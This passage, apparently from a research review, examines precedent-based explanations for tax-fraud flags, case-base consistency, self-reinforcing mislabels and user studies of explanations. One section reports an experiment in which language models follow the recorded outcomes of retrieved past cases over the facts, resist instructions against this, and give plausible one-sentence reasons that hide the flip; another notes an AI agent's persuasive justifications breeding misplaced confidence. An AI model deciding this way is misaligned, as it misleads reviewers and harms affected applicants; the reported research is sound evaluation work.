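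However, Weerts and colleagues concluded that the single most similar case may not be enough. The bank's analysts found the neighbour display useful and easy to use, but this conclusion comes from a simulation without real users. Weerts and colleagues assumed that an analyst's confidence in an alert would follow the share of fraud among the neighbours, and tested whether this share separated real fraud from false alarms better than the model's own score did. On the bank's data, it typically took about 20 neighbours to beat the score.

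A study of Dutch decisions on medical fitness to drive supports the same conclusion. Peters and colleagues report that, across more than 30,000 cases, ordinary case-based reasoning predicted the outcomes more accurately than methods that relied purely on precedential constraint. If that also holds for tax, an auditor should use many neighbours to judge how likely a flag is to be right, and the single precedent to decide which facts to check.

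## When a cited precedent does not support the flag

In its original form, AF-CBA can find a precedent for a flag even when the flag is wrong, so an auditor cannot assume that a flag is right just because it comes with a precedent.

### A justification for every prediction

Suppose a model wrongly flags another VAT refund claim, *g*. The business registered 60 months ago and is reclaiming 10% of its turnover. Its suppliers' records match 98% of its invoices, and it has filed late once. To defend the prediction "fraud", the proponent can still cite claim A, which had a refund share of 0.35, 8 months since registration, 55% of invoices matched and one late filing. The opponent points out that *g* is a weaker case of fraud on three of the four dimensions. The claims are equal on late filings, so the proponent has no stronger dimension to set against those three. The rules let it answer anyway:

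*Compensates*(A, ∅, {(refund share, 0.10), (months, 60), (invoices matched, 98%)})

With an empty compensation, the proponent simply asserts that the differences between the cited precedent and the flagged case don't matter, and the opponent has no reply. The proponent can also use it to answer any counterexample with a transformation.

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* proves that this always works. The proponent needs only one past case that had the predicted outcome and that the focus case equals or exceeds on at least one dimension. A case base of any size will almost always contain one.

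The existence of a justification is therefore no evidence that a flag is right. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

odds that the flag is right, given a justification = odds before × (chance of a justification if the flag is right / chance of one if it is wrong)

Both chances are 1, so the odds do not change. In the earlier example of a million returns, 14% of the flags were right, and 14% would still be right if the authority attached a precedent to every flag.

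Prakken and Ratsma concede that this kind of justification is weak, but argue that its content is informative. If a precedent forces the predicted outcome, the auditor learns that. If no precedent forces either outcome, the auditor learns which assumptions the prediction needs. If a precedent forces the opposite outcome, the auditor learns that accepting the prediction means contradicting an earlier decision. For *g*, the justification lists three differences and nothing that offsets them, which ought to make the auditor doubt the flag.

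An auditor learns less from a forced outcome if wrong predictions are often forced too. Prakken and Ratsma measured how often this happens, using the predictions of ordinary machine-learning models.

| Data | Right predictions that a precedent forces | Wrong predictions that a precedent forces |
|---|---|---|
| 500 university applicants | 95.1% | 68.8% |
| 500 telecom customers | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| All 7,032 telecom customers | 96.9% | 93.5% |

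On the full telecom data, nearly all the wrong predictions came with a precedent that had no relevant differences from the focus case. If the same rates held for the tax flags, the chance that a flag is right would rise from 13.9% to 14.3% when a precedent forces "fraud" and fall to about 7% when none does. An auditor would therefore learn much more from the absence of such a precedent than from its presence, but would rarely see a case without one.

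The size of the case base is part of the reason, because having more past cases makes it easier to find one that was weaker than the focus case and still got the predicted outcome, whichever outcome that is. If a tax authority adds thousands of audits a year, its precedents will probably look increasingly conclusive without becoming more reliable.

Empty compensation is easier to interpret, because correct outcomes seldom need it. Prakken and Ratsma sampled 500 cases from each of three data sets and found only one case out of the 1,500 in which every best precedent required it. A program could warn the auditor when this happens.

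### When past cases conflict

Real case bases contain decisions that contradict one another. Suppose the authority adds claim E, which an auditor cleared, to the VAT case base.

| Claim | Refund as a share of turnover | Months since registration | Invoices matched | Late filings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus case *f* | 0.40 | 5 | 60% | 2 | fraud (predicted) |
| B | 0.30 | 9 | 70% | 1 | fraud |
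| E | 0.45 | 4 | 50% | 3 | legitimate |

As before, B forces "fraud". But *f* looks better than E on every dimension, and the auditor cleared E, so by the same a fortiori reasoning E forces "legitimate". AF-CBA can now justify either prediction without empty compensation. If the model predicts fraud, the short text that names B as the binding precedent is accurate, but an auditor who reads it will not find out about E.

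Perhaps E came from a new exporter, which had good reason to reclaim a large share of its turnover, but the table doesn't record this. Adding a column for exporters, with exporting as a sign against fraud, would remove the conflict. If *f* comes from a business that sells only at home, it lacks a sign against fraud that E had, so E no longer forces a decision and B still forces "fraud". If *f* comes from an exporter too, B no longer binds and E forces "legitimate". But someone would have to go back through the old files and fill in the column for every past claim.

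*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple measure of such conflicts. A past case is inconsistent if another case forces the opposite outcome for it, and the consistency of a case base is the share of its cases that are consistent. A, B and C were fully consistent. Adding E lowers consistency from 100% to 25%, because E conflicts with both A and B, and only C remains consistent.

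Researchers have measured the consistency of several real or realistic data sets:

| Data | Cases | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% |
| University applicants, admitted or refused | 500 | 79.8% |
| Dutch drivers, fit or unfit to drive | 15,843 | 54.5% |
| Telecom customers, staying or leaving | 7,032 | 48.4% |
| US defendants, reoffending or not (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 8% |

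The figures are only roughly comparable, because the researchers set the tendencies of the dimensions in different ways. When van Woerkom and colleagues estimated the tendencies by logistic regression instead of simple correlation, far more of the telecom customers were consistent. Sample size also affects the figures. In a sample of 500 telecom customers, Prakken and Ratsma found that 84.2% were consistent.

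The COMPAS data, named after a risk-assessment program used by US courts, record whether people reoffended within two years. Van Woerkom and colleagues traced the very low figure to a few extreme cases. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend. Most people in the data look like a lower risk than he did, so his case forces "will not reoffend" for 4,036 of them, including 1,765 who did. The case of a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend forces "will reoffend" for nearly 5,000 people.

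The researchers then cut the data down to age and earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the results of a short rule based on those two facts. The relabelled data were fully consistent. They explain that a person's behaviour does not follow precedent, whereas an official's assessment of risk can.

The label "fraud" in the case base records an auditor's decision about whether a business owner lied. Whether the owner lied is a fact about that owner, and one newcomer's honesty does not make the next newcomer honest. If every auditor applied the same crude rule, the labels would be consistent but could still be wrong about many of the owners.

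This also makes it risky to clean up a case base by deleting its exceptions. Prakken and Ratsma could make the telecom data consistent by removing the most conflicting 11% of cases. In the VAT example, deleting E alone would make the case base consistent, but it would also remove the only record of an honest exporter.

Conflicts can be useful if somebody looks into them. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, by van Woerkom et al., revealed a problem in those data that had apparently gone unnoticed through years of scrutiny. Conflicts can also signal when a reviewer should be careful. The best model Prakken and Ratsma tried on the telecom customers scored 0.89 out of 1 for predictive performance on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones.

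### Letting the precedents decide

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand instead of explaining ones that they cannot. In a 2026 paper, Peters and colleagues tested whether AF-CBA could be such a model. Their program runs the dispute twice, once for each outcome, and no longer accepts an empty compensation. If it can justify only one outcome, it predicts that one. If it can justify both or neither, it predicts the outcome that is more common in the data.

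They compared AF-CBA with standard models on four data sets, training on part of each and testing on the rest. The table gives the accuracy of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and of AF-CBA with the simpler SHAP-based test for compensation. The last two columns show how often AF-CBA could justify both outcomes, with that test and with the more elaborate 2025 version.

| Data | Share of the more common outcome | Random forest accuracy | AF-CBA accuracy | Both justified (simpler) | Both justified (elaborate) |
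|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University applicants | 92% | 92% | 93% | 25% | 12% |
| Telecom customers | 73% | 79% | 76% | 81% | 16% |
| Terrorist incidents, suicide attack or not | 95% | 98% | 95% | 25% | 12% |
| COMPAS | 66% | 66% | 66% | 97% | 86% |

AF-CBA comes within three percentage points of the random forest on every dataset, but it also comes within three points of a program that ignores the facts and always guesses the more common outcome. On COMPAS, the simpler version of AF-CBA did almost the same thing as that program, because precedents gave a clear answer for only 3% of people and it guessed the more common outcome for the rest. Peters and colleagues warn that in such cases the performance is due to this fallback rule. On a stricter measure, which gives 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect prediction, the simpler version scored 0.07 on COMPAS and the random forest scored 0.22.

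AF-CBA did better when it could justify only one outcome. On COMPAS, the elaborate version was right in 75% of such cases, against 71% for the random forest. On the telecom customers, the simpler version was right in 95% and the forest in 94%. On the terrorist incidents, AF-CBA did not beat the forest even in these cases. The forest's accuracy on telecom customers also rose, from 79% to 94%, so AF-CBA seems to justify only one outcome mainly in cases that are easy for any method.

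A program that ran the dispute for both outcomes could help an auditor by reporting whether the past cases support only "fraud" or both "fraud" and "legitimate". If they support both, the auditor would know that the cited precedent does not settle whether the flagged case is fraud.

Peters and colleagues also suggest letting AF-CBA decide the clear cases and a conventional model decide the rest, with AF-CBA still justifying the conventional model's predictions. For tax, this would be a step backwards because it would bring back the guaranteed justification for exactly those claims where the precedents conflict or none applies. They also mention the presumption of innocence as a possible fallback, which suits an accusation of fraud much better.

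### Decisions on fitness to drive

*An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, by Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, comes closest to a test on an administrative authority's own decisions. In the Netherlands, a medical expert decides whether an applicant with health problems is fit to drive if clear rules don't settle the matter. The researchers had 30,584 such decisions but could apply a fortiori reasoning to only 15,843, because the others contained free text that has no natural order from better to worse. Although an expert at the licensing authority checked the tendency of each of the 123 dimensions by hand, 45.5% of the 15,843 cases conflicted with another decision.

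Four programs were then used to predict the experts' decisions in 7,630 test cases. One copied the outcome of the most similar past case and agreed with the experts 91.8% of the time. Two relied on precedents that force an outcome. Otherwise, one of them assumed that the applicant was fit, and the other that the applicant was unfit. They agreed with the experts 69.6% and 63.9% of the time, respectively. The last program followed a forced outcome if there was exactly one, and otherwise copied the most similar case. It agreed with the experts 91.2% of the time.

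According to the published counts, exactly one outcome was forced in each of 2,926 test cases, and it agreed with the expert's decision in 2,742 of them (93.7%). Taking the outcome of the most similar case did slightly better, matching the expert's decision in 2,785 (95.2%). Both figures measure agreement with the experts, who may themselves have been wrong.

Nouwens and colleagues give several reasons why experts depart from precedent. They may know things that are not in the data, forget relevant cases, make errors in reasoning, or disagree with one another. A program with access only to the data cannot distinguish between these reasons, although the first is a good reason to ignore a precedent and the second is not. In informal discussions, the authority's staff particularly valued learning about possible inconsistencies and about changes in their decisions over time. The method is probably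 better suited to this more modest use than to justifying decisions.

### Missing labels and copied mistakes

The Dutch experts decided every case in their case base, but a tax authority has labels mainly for returns that looked suspicious. Its cleared precedents are therefore mostly odd-looking returns that turned out to be honest. Ordinary honest returns and frauds that no model flagged leave no precedents.

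*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, by Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), deals with this problem at the IRS. Besides its targeted audits, the agency audited about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, although the number was falling. It bases its Discriminant Index Function and its estimates of unpaid tax on these random audits, not the targeted ones. The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate other ways of choosing returns. When a program always picked the returns with the highest predicted yield, its estimates for the whole population were substantially off. Adding even a few random picks greatly reduced the error.

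They also proposed a method that gives every return some chance of an audit, with a higher chance for riskier ones, and then corrects for those chances. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims have high risk scores. The authority audits half of these and finds 20 frauds. It audits 2% of the other 900, which is 18 claims, and finds one. Among the audited claims, 21 of 68, or 31%, are fraudulent. To correct this, each fraud is divided by its chance of an audit:

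estimated frauds = 20 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.02 = 40 + 50 = 90

The estimate for all 1,000 claims is 9%. It is right on average but unstable, because the single low-risk fraud counts as 50. The drawback of random audits is that they put some honest people through an examination without any reason in their returns.

This correction would improve an estimate of how many similar claims are fraudulent, but it would not change a forced outcome, which depends on a single precedent, even an unrepresentative one. Random audits would help with forced outcomes by adding cleared cases that can serve as counterexamples.

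Existing labels can also be wrong, and a wrong label can produce its own support. Suppose the owner of *f* had just bought equipment and the claim was honest.

1. The model flags *f*. The auditor is short of time, does not ask for the purchase invoices and confirms the flag, so *f* enters the case base as fraud.
2. Ten later claims look at least as suspicious as *f* on all four dimensions. The model flags them, and *f* now forces "fraud" for every one.
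3. Eight of the ten are honest, but the auditors see a flag and a binding precedent and confirm all ten.
4. The case base now holds eleven frauds of this type and no cleared claims. By the relative measure of authoritativeness, *f* scores 11/11, or 1, because every comparable case agrees with it.
5. The authority retrains the model on these labels, and the model gives new businesses with large refunds higher scores than before.

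If the auditors had examined the ten claims properly, they would have cleared eight, and *f* would score 3/11, or 0.27. The case base would also have been less consistent by van Woerkom and colleagues' measure, because the eight cleared claims would conflict with *f*. High consistency may therefore mean that auditors judge alike, or that they all accept the model's output.

To tell these apart, the authority needs some labels that do not depend on the flag. Auditors could examine a random sample of past cases without seeing the scores or precedents. The IRS's random audits come close, since they check nearly every line of a return. A successful appeal can also expose a wrong label, but this helps only if somebody then corrects the case base and any later decisions that relied on the old entry.

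### A database row and a court ruling

Courts make mistakes and contradict themselves too, but they have rules for dealing with this. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) turns some of these rules into a formal model, based on common-law systems such as that of England and Wales. Besides the facts and outcome of each case, the model records which court decided it, when, and which other courts that court's decisions bind.

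With this information a program can filter conflicting precedents. It discards any that have been overruled, meaning that a court with the power to overrule them later decided a relevantly similar case the other way. It also discards decisions by the same court that were *per incuriam*, or made in ignorance of a binding authority. Of the decisions that remain, it follows the most recent one from the highest court. Di Florio and colleagues prove that this procedure gives a single answer whenever at least one binding precedent is left and no two of the highest court's decisions count as simultaneous.

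The VAT table cannot support any of these steps. Suppose an auditor confirmed the flag on B after a ten-minute check, and a tax tribunal later cleared E after reading its export documents. A lawyer would give E far more weight. AF-CBA gives the two equal weight, or ranks them by how many similar cases agree with each, so many hasty confirmations could outweigh the tribunal's decision.

Adding the missing columns would help in that example but not in most others, because nearly all the records come from auditors of the same rank. According to Di Florio and colleagues, the decisions of the English County Courts, which are near the bottom of the hierarchy, bind nobody. An audit result is at best comparable to a County Court decision, and usually comes without a judge, a hearing or published reasons. Preferring the most recent decision would not help either, because if auditors have been copying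 an error, that decision repeats it.

AF-CBA's inventors use court precedent as a model for arguments and do not claim that a training record has legal force. But an auditor who reads that claim B "forces" the outcome may forget that distinction. A longer but more accurate wording would be "An auditor reached this conclusion in a case that looked weaker on these four points."

### How recorded outcomes sway language models

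Some organisations now give past cases to a language model and let it propose the decision. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested whether such models respond to the facts of the past cases or to their recorded outcomes. They paraphrased nine public policies, including the IRS's penalty-relief rules, and wrote 65 requests that were close calls under them. They gave the model each request along with the written rules and three nearly identical past cases, then changed only the recorded outcomes.

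The table shows how often the main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved the requests. Without past cases it approved 51.5%.

| Outcome recorded for the three past cases | Past cases whose facts call for approval | Past cases whose facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded outcomes from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by an average of 39.1 percentage points, although the rules and all the facts stayed the same. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria reduced the effect to 21.8 points. A direct instruction not to rely on recorded decisions reduced it only to 29.1 points.

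The facts of the past cases had a separate, opposite effect. A request did worse when it appeared beside cases that clearly deserved approval, perhaps because it looked weak in comparison. An auditor's assistant built this way might treat a doubtful claim more harshly after reading about several clearly valid ones.

Yao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna moved toward the recorded outcomes by 11 to 28 points. They detected no such effect in the largest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though Sol moved slightly away from the recorded outcomes in one set of tests. The facts of past cases, without recorded outcomes, still moved all six Claude and GPT models by 13 to 41 points. The researchers chose the requests because they were difficult for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's figures probably overstate the effect on routine cases.

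In another test, a search program picked the past cases from a store, as it would in an office. Reversing every outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. With near-copies of each request removed from the store, the shift was still 15.6 points. The language model copied mistakes from past cases, as the auditor did in the VAT example.

The models also had to give a one-sentence reason for each decision. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek refused the request all six times when the three past cases were labeled "denied", and approved it all six times when the same cases were labeled "approved". One reason it gave for approving was that the advertised hot water did not function, which the policy covers. A reviewer would have found a plausible application of the rule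 and no sign that changing three labels had reversed the decision.

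## What experiments with fraud reviewers and auditors found

A limited search found no laboratory or tax-office experiment that tested explanations by precedent with tax auditors. In August 2026, Peters and colleagues, who developed AF-CBA, wrote that a systematic user study was still needed to find out when people consider such methods interpretable enough in practice.

So far, the researchers have measured the arguments but have not tested the people who read them. On the telecom customer data, a standard decision tree had 1,091 endpoints, while AF-CBA's disputes averaged between two and six branches, depending on the version. The researchers also mention a rougher test that some practitioners might use, whether the whole argument fits on a sheet of A4. A short argument is easier to read, but its length does not show whether it will help an auditor judge the case better.

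The formal disputes may also be harder to follow than they look. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers asked five AI-and-law researchers to write argumentation rules for classifying reports of online fraud. The three who worked without a language model struggled to see which arguments attacked which until they drew a diagram. They were building a system rather than reviewing cases, but they probably knew more about formal argument than most auditors do.

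The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of explanation or reviewer. It helps to distinguish four outcomes. Accuracy is the share of cases that reviewers decide correctly, and speed is the time they take. Confidence is how sure they say they are, and ratings of trust or usefulness are closely related to it. The quality of written reasons is how well what a reviewer writes in the file supports the decision.

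An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. The fourth matters most on appeal, because an appeals officer reads the auditor's reasons and has little use for the auditor's confidence. None of the studies below reports grading the quality of written reasons, and only one analysed what reviewers wrote.

### Payment-fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two experiments involved the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk payments and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts decide on the rest.

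In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score on new payments, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from three feature-attribution methods: SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction; and TreeInterpreter, which works on models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six inputs that moved the score most, with red for those that raised it and green for those that lowered it.

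Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp. Each condition had 500 payments, compared with 200 or 300 in the first experiment.

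| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Sure of their decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 60 | 79 | 12% |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 45 | 51 | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 82% | 46 | 67 | 27% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 81% | 43 | 66 | 33% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 83% | 50 | 58 | 36% |
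| Data, score and random inputs | not tested | 83% | not tested | 56 | about as with score alone |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | not tested | 81% | not tested | 62 | about as with score alone |

In the 2021 study, analysts decided faster with the score, but it seemed to make them less accurate. They were right only 51% of the time, about as often as random guessing would be when half the payments are fraudulent. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, although the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, while explanations slowed them down and did not improve accuracy.

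The artificial fraud rate in the 2021 experiment probably explains part of the reversal. Analysts who are used to seeing few frauds will approve most payments, and with the score on screen they approved about 77%, even though half were fraudulent. The second experiment is the better guide for tax because its fraud rate is close to the 14% in the earlier example of a million returns.

At such rates, however, an analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, which is better than any condition in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore preferred a measure of the money that wrong decisions cost the retailer, called percent dollar regret:

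regret = [Σ (*β* + *δλ*)*v* over honest orders blocked + Σ *αv* over fraudulent orders approved] / Σ (1 + *λ*)*v* over all honest orders

Here *v* is the value of an order and *λ* is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of *v*. *β* is the chance of losing the blocked sale, *δ* is the chance of losing the customer's future spending, and *α* is the cost of a missed fraud per dollar.

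Suppose there are ten orders of $100, two of them fraudulent, with *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.2 and *α* = 3. Perfect decisions would be worth $1,600. An analyst who catches both frauds but blocks two honest orders is 80% accurate and loses $140, or 9% of that value. An analyst who approves everything is also 80% accurate but loses $600, or 38%.

On this measure, the analysts lost 8.9% with the score alone, 9.7% with SHAP, 10% with TreeInterpreter and 11.6% with LIME. None of the explanations differed significantly from the score alone. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest losses of all the conditions, so a manager who chose an explanation method by accuracy might have picked the most expensive one.

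A tax authority that used this measure would also need to count the burden on taxpayers it accuses of fraud, who have to answer the accusation. The retailer has no equivalent burden to count, because a customer whose payment fails can use another card.

Explanations increased analysts' confidence. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, and they rated the information on the screen more highly with LIME. But they passed cases to senior colleagues about as often, and their decisions were no better.

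The reviewers also recognized that the sham explanations were bad and rated them low, but they decided about as well with random inputs as with real explanations. This is partly reassuring because it suggests that experienced reviewers can ignore a useless explanation. In a tax office, though, an explanation that nobody relied on can still end up in the file as the stated reason for the decision.

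These results don't rule out a small benefit. With 500 payments per condition, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about five percentage points either way, and that doesn't account for the added uncertainty from having only three people make all the decisions. In 2022, the analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the sham ones last, so some of the difference in speed may come from practice. They also got no feedback during the experiment, whereas at work they regularly learned which decisions had been wrong. With feedback, they might have learned to use the explanations better over time.

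In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the analysts with machine-learning models in the same setting. Again, no explanation method did better than providing no explanation. Such simulations are an inexpensive way to rule out weak methods before recruiting people, but agreement with a single human experiment is only limited evidence that they can replace human experiments.

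### How explanations changed what reviewers wrote

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, studied reviewers' reasons as well as their decisions. Their 159 participants were mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning, and the data were not about fraud, so the results may not carry over to experienced auditors.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw census records of people who, according to a model, earned more than $50,000 a year, and judged whether the model was right. They saw each of ten records twice, first with only the model's score and then with a SHAP explanation added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and a statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five points. In a separate set of tasks, participants reported about the same mental effort with and without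 SHAP.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, who checked a model's predictions about pupils' mathematics grades and wrote down a reason after every decision. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, and the data on speed were inconclusive.

The reasons people gave did change. For one pupil, 2 of the 20 people who saw only the score mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who also saw SHAP. The researchers found such shifts for five of the fourteen pupils. People who saw SHAP generally mentioned its highly ranked inputs more often, and the researchers found no case where this led them to stop mentioning other facts.

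More of the students' notes cited a specific fact when they had SHAP explanations, but the students were no more likely to be right. If tax auditors respond the same way, model explanations could make their files look better reasoned without improving their decisions.

SHAP may still help auditors, because it drew attention to facts that people had overlooked, and an auditor can ask the taxpayer about such facts. The experiment could not show this benefit because the students could not investigate anything. Weerts and colleagues also compared only which facts people mentioned, not whether their reasons were good.

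After the first experiment, the students discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports. They relied most on the facts of each record, then on the model's score. When a SHAP explanation matched their intuition, they took it as a sign that the prediction was right. When it didn't, they typically adjusted the score up or down in their heads. Some groups cited the true outcome of a similar record as evidence, although nobody had given them a system for finding precedents.

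The reason a reviewer copies from an explanation also depends on the software that produced it. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared only 53% of their listed inputs, though they explained the same scores. LIME's explanations were much more repetitive, and one input appeared in about 90% of them. On a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed, they agreed with one another most when they used LIME. They may have agreed only because they kept reading the same input, though a tax authority might welcome the agreement as a sign of equal treatment.

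A coherent justification written by an AI system can also create misplaced confidence without reflecting better judgement. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found this in an evaluation where an AI agent could depart from a fraud classifier's result and write a justification for doing so. The paper recommends that researchers measure reliance on a system's output separately from reliance on its explanation. This distinction will matter for tax if agents such as the one the IRS is piloting begin to write up cases as well as prepare them.

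### What similar cases add

The Dutch bank's display of similar past transactions is closer to explanation by precedent, but there is little evidence from real users. Weerts and colleagues had four of the bank's fraud analysts try it in individual sessions, think aloud while they worked, and fill in a short survey about its usefulness and ease of use. The study measured the analysts' opinions of the display, not their accuracy or speed.

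The analysts' comments while working were more informative than the survey. The display made visible their existing hunches about which fraud rules were trustworthy, so the researchers expected it to help most with cases for which an analyst had not yet developed a strong intuition. In a tax office, it would therefore help new recruits most, but they are also the least able to recognise a misleading precedent.

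*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides better evidence, though from a different task. The paper reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. Some participants saw the two most similar past reviews, some saw the review with words highlighted by LIME, and some saw it with words highlighted at random.

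| Explanation | Gain in accuracy over no explanation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Similar cases helped people, while the payment-fraud experiments did not find that feature attributions helped. But random highlighting helped almost as much as similar cases, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the similar reviews.

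Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive or negative. The effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. The researchers explain the contrast using a method to estimate, before running a study, the most an explanation could help.

The method compares three scores. *R*₀ is the best score for someone who knows only how common each outcome is. *R*ₕ is the best score that one could get from reviewers' unaided decisions. *R*ₓ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has all the data on a case and knows how such data relate to outcomes. Then:

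value of the case data = *R*ₓ − *R*₀

most that reviewers could still gain from the data = *R*ₓ − *R*ₕ

Suppose that 14% of flags are right and that the score is accuracy. Someone who dismissed every flag would be right 86% of the time, so *R*₀ is 0.86. If the best possible use of the tax return would give 0.92, the data can raise accuracy by six points. If auditors already reach 0.90 unaided, even a perfect explanation of those data could add only two points. Explanations had roughly the same limited room to help people judge whether a product review was positive, because people could already do most of that task themselves. People were much worse at spotting deception, so explanations could add more there.

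Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation. A program computes the explanation from the case data and the prediction, so it adds no information about the outcome. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the data.

The proof assumes someone who already knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome. Real auditors don't know this, but they could learn some of it from past cases with recorded outcomes. They would learn much less from a single precedent that a program picked to support the flag.

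The data may also lack evidence that the auditor needs, such as purchase invoices. An explanation that leads the auditor to request them could therefore be worth more than the formula allows. When reviewers already have information that the model lacks, Guo and colleagues adjust the upper limit by adding the reviewers' decisions to the data, but they do not estimate the value of evidence that a reviewer has yet to collect.

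Guo and colleagues cite a broader meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies included explanations, which did not significantly improve decision quality.

### Two studies with tax cases

In *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain*, Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues (2024) built a prototype fraud detector with data from the Buenos Aires tax authority. Taking the taxpayer's point of view, two of the paper's authors, both with legal backgrounds, assessed several ways of explaining its results. No auditors took part, and nobody decided any cases, so the study provides expert opinion on the explanations but does not measure reviewers' accuracy, speed or confidence.

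The two lawyers rated each method from one to three for comprehensibility (whether a taxpayer could understand it without an AI expert) and for assessability (how far it would help a taxpayer contest the result). The authors with legal backgrounds had found the raw outputs so hard to understand that their technical colleagues first had to add plain-language descriptions.

LIME did best among the methods that explain a black-box model, but the researchers did not think it good enough for direct use in tax decisions. Counterfactuals did worse than their reputation among lawyers might suggest. According to one of them, the taxpayer would not have been suspected of fraud if the authority had lacked data on their deductions, but a taxpayer cannot act on that.

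A Bayesian rule list, which is a short series of "if" and "else" statements with a probability of fraud for each, received the highest marks. It was also by far the least accurate model, classifying 31% of test cases correctly, while the others scored between 59% and 66%. In one representative test, it marked 132 of 150 honest taxpayers as fraudulent.

The last line of the list shows that something is wrong, because it gives a 98.1% probability of fraud to any taxpayer who meets none of the earlier conditions. A taxpayer's lawyer could read that line and challenge it, which is an advantage over a black box. But the explanation's high ratings did not show whether the flags were right.

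The labels were also questionable, because the data recorded "fraud" when an assessed figure differed from the tax base by more than 10% over a quarter, without considering intent. Every explanation of this detector's output therefore explains why it predicted a discrepancy, even if the screen shows the word "fraud".

*Understanding Provenance* (2026), a preprint from the company Epalea, describes a study in which 25 domain experts assessed five predictions about the risk that a taxpayer was not complying with the rules. Each prediction came with its chain of evidence, the weight and credibility of each source, and the uncertainty of the result. The experts rated their understanding at 3.34 and their trust at 3.38 on a five-point scale.

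The experts accepted 80% of the confident and correct predictions and between 72% and 80% of the borderline or mixed ones. The preprint takes this as evidence that they relied on the system appropriately. With 25 experts, the difference between 72% and 80% is only two people. The figures could equally mean that the experts relied on the system too much, since 72% accepted even the prediction they doubted most. The abstract mentions no comparison group that saw the predictions without the explanations, so the effect of the explanations on any of the four outcomes is unknown.

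### What a test with tax auditors would need

The flaws of these experiments suggest how to test explanations by precedent properly. All the auditors would see the same kind of flag and score. Some would get no explanation, some the usual AF-CBA text, and some a fuller text that also cites the best precedent on the other side. Another group would get a past case chosen at random, because the sham explanations in the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues and the random highlighting of hotel reviews performed nearly the same as the real versions.

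The cases would need reliable answers and a realistic share of wrong flags. The IRS's random audits, which do not depend on flags, could supply the answers. The auditors should also be able to ask for records, as they can at work. The payment analysts and the students had to decide from what was on the screen or, at most, pass the case on.

Recruiting enough people would be difficult. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% needs about 900 decisions in each group, and more if each auditor makes many of them. Former tax auditors could help, and would be a better substitute for serving ones than students are. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of explanations in predictive policing, recruited 12 Dutch police officers who had retired within the previous five years, along with 180 lay people.

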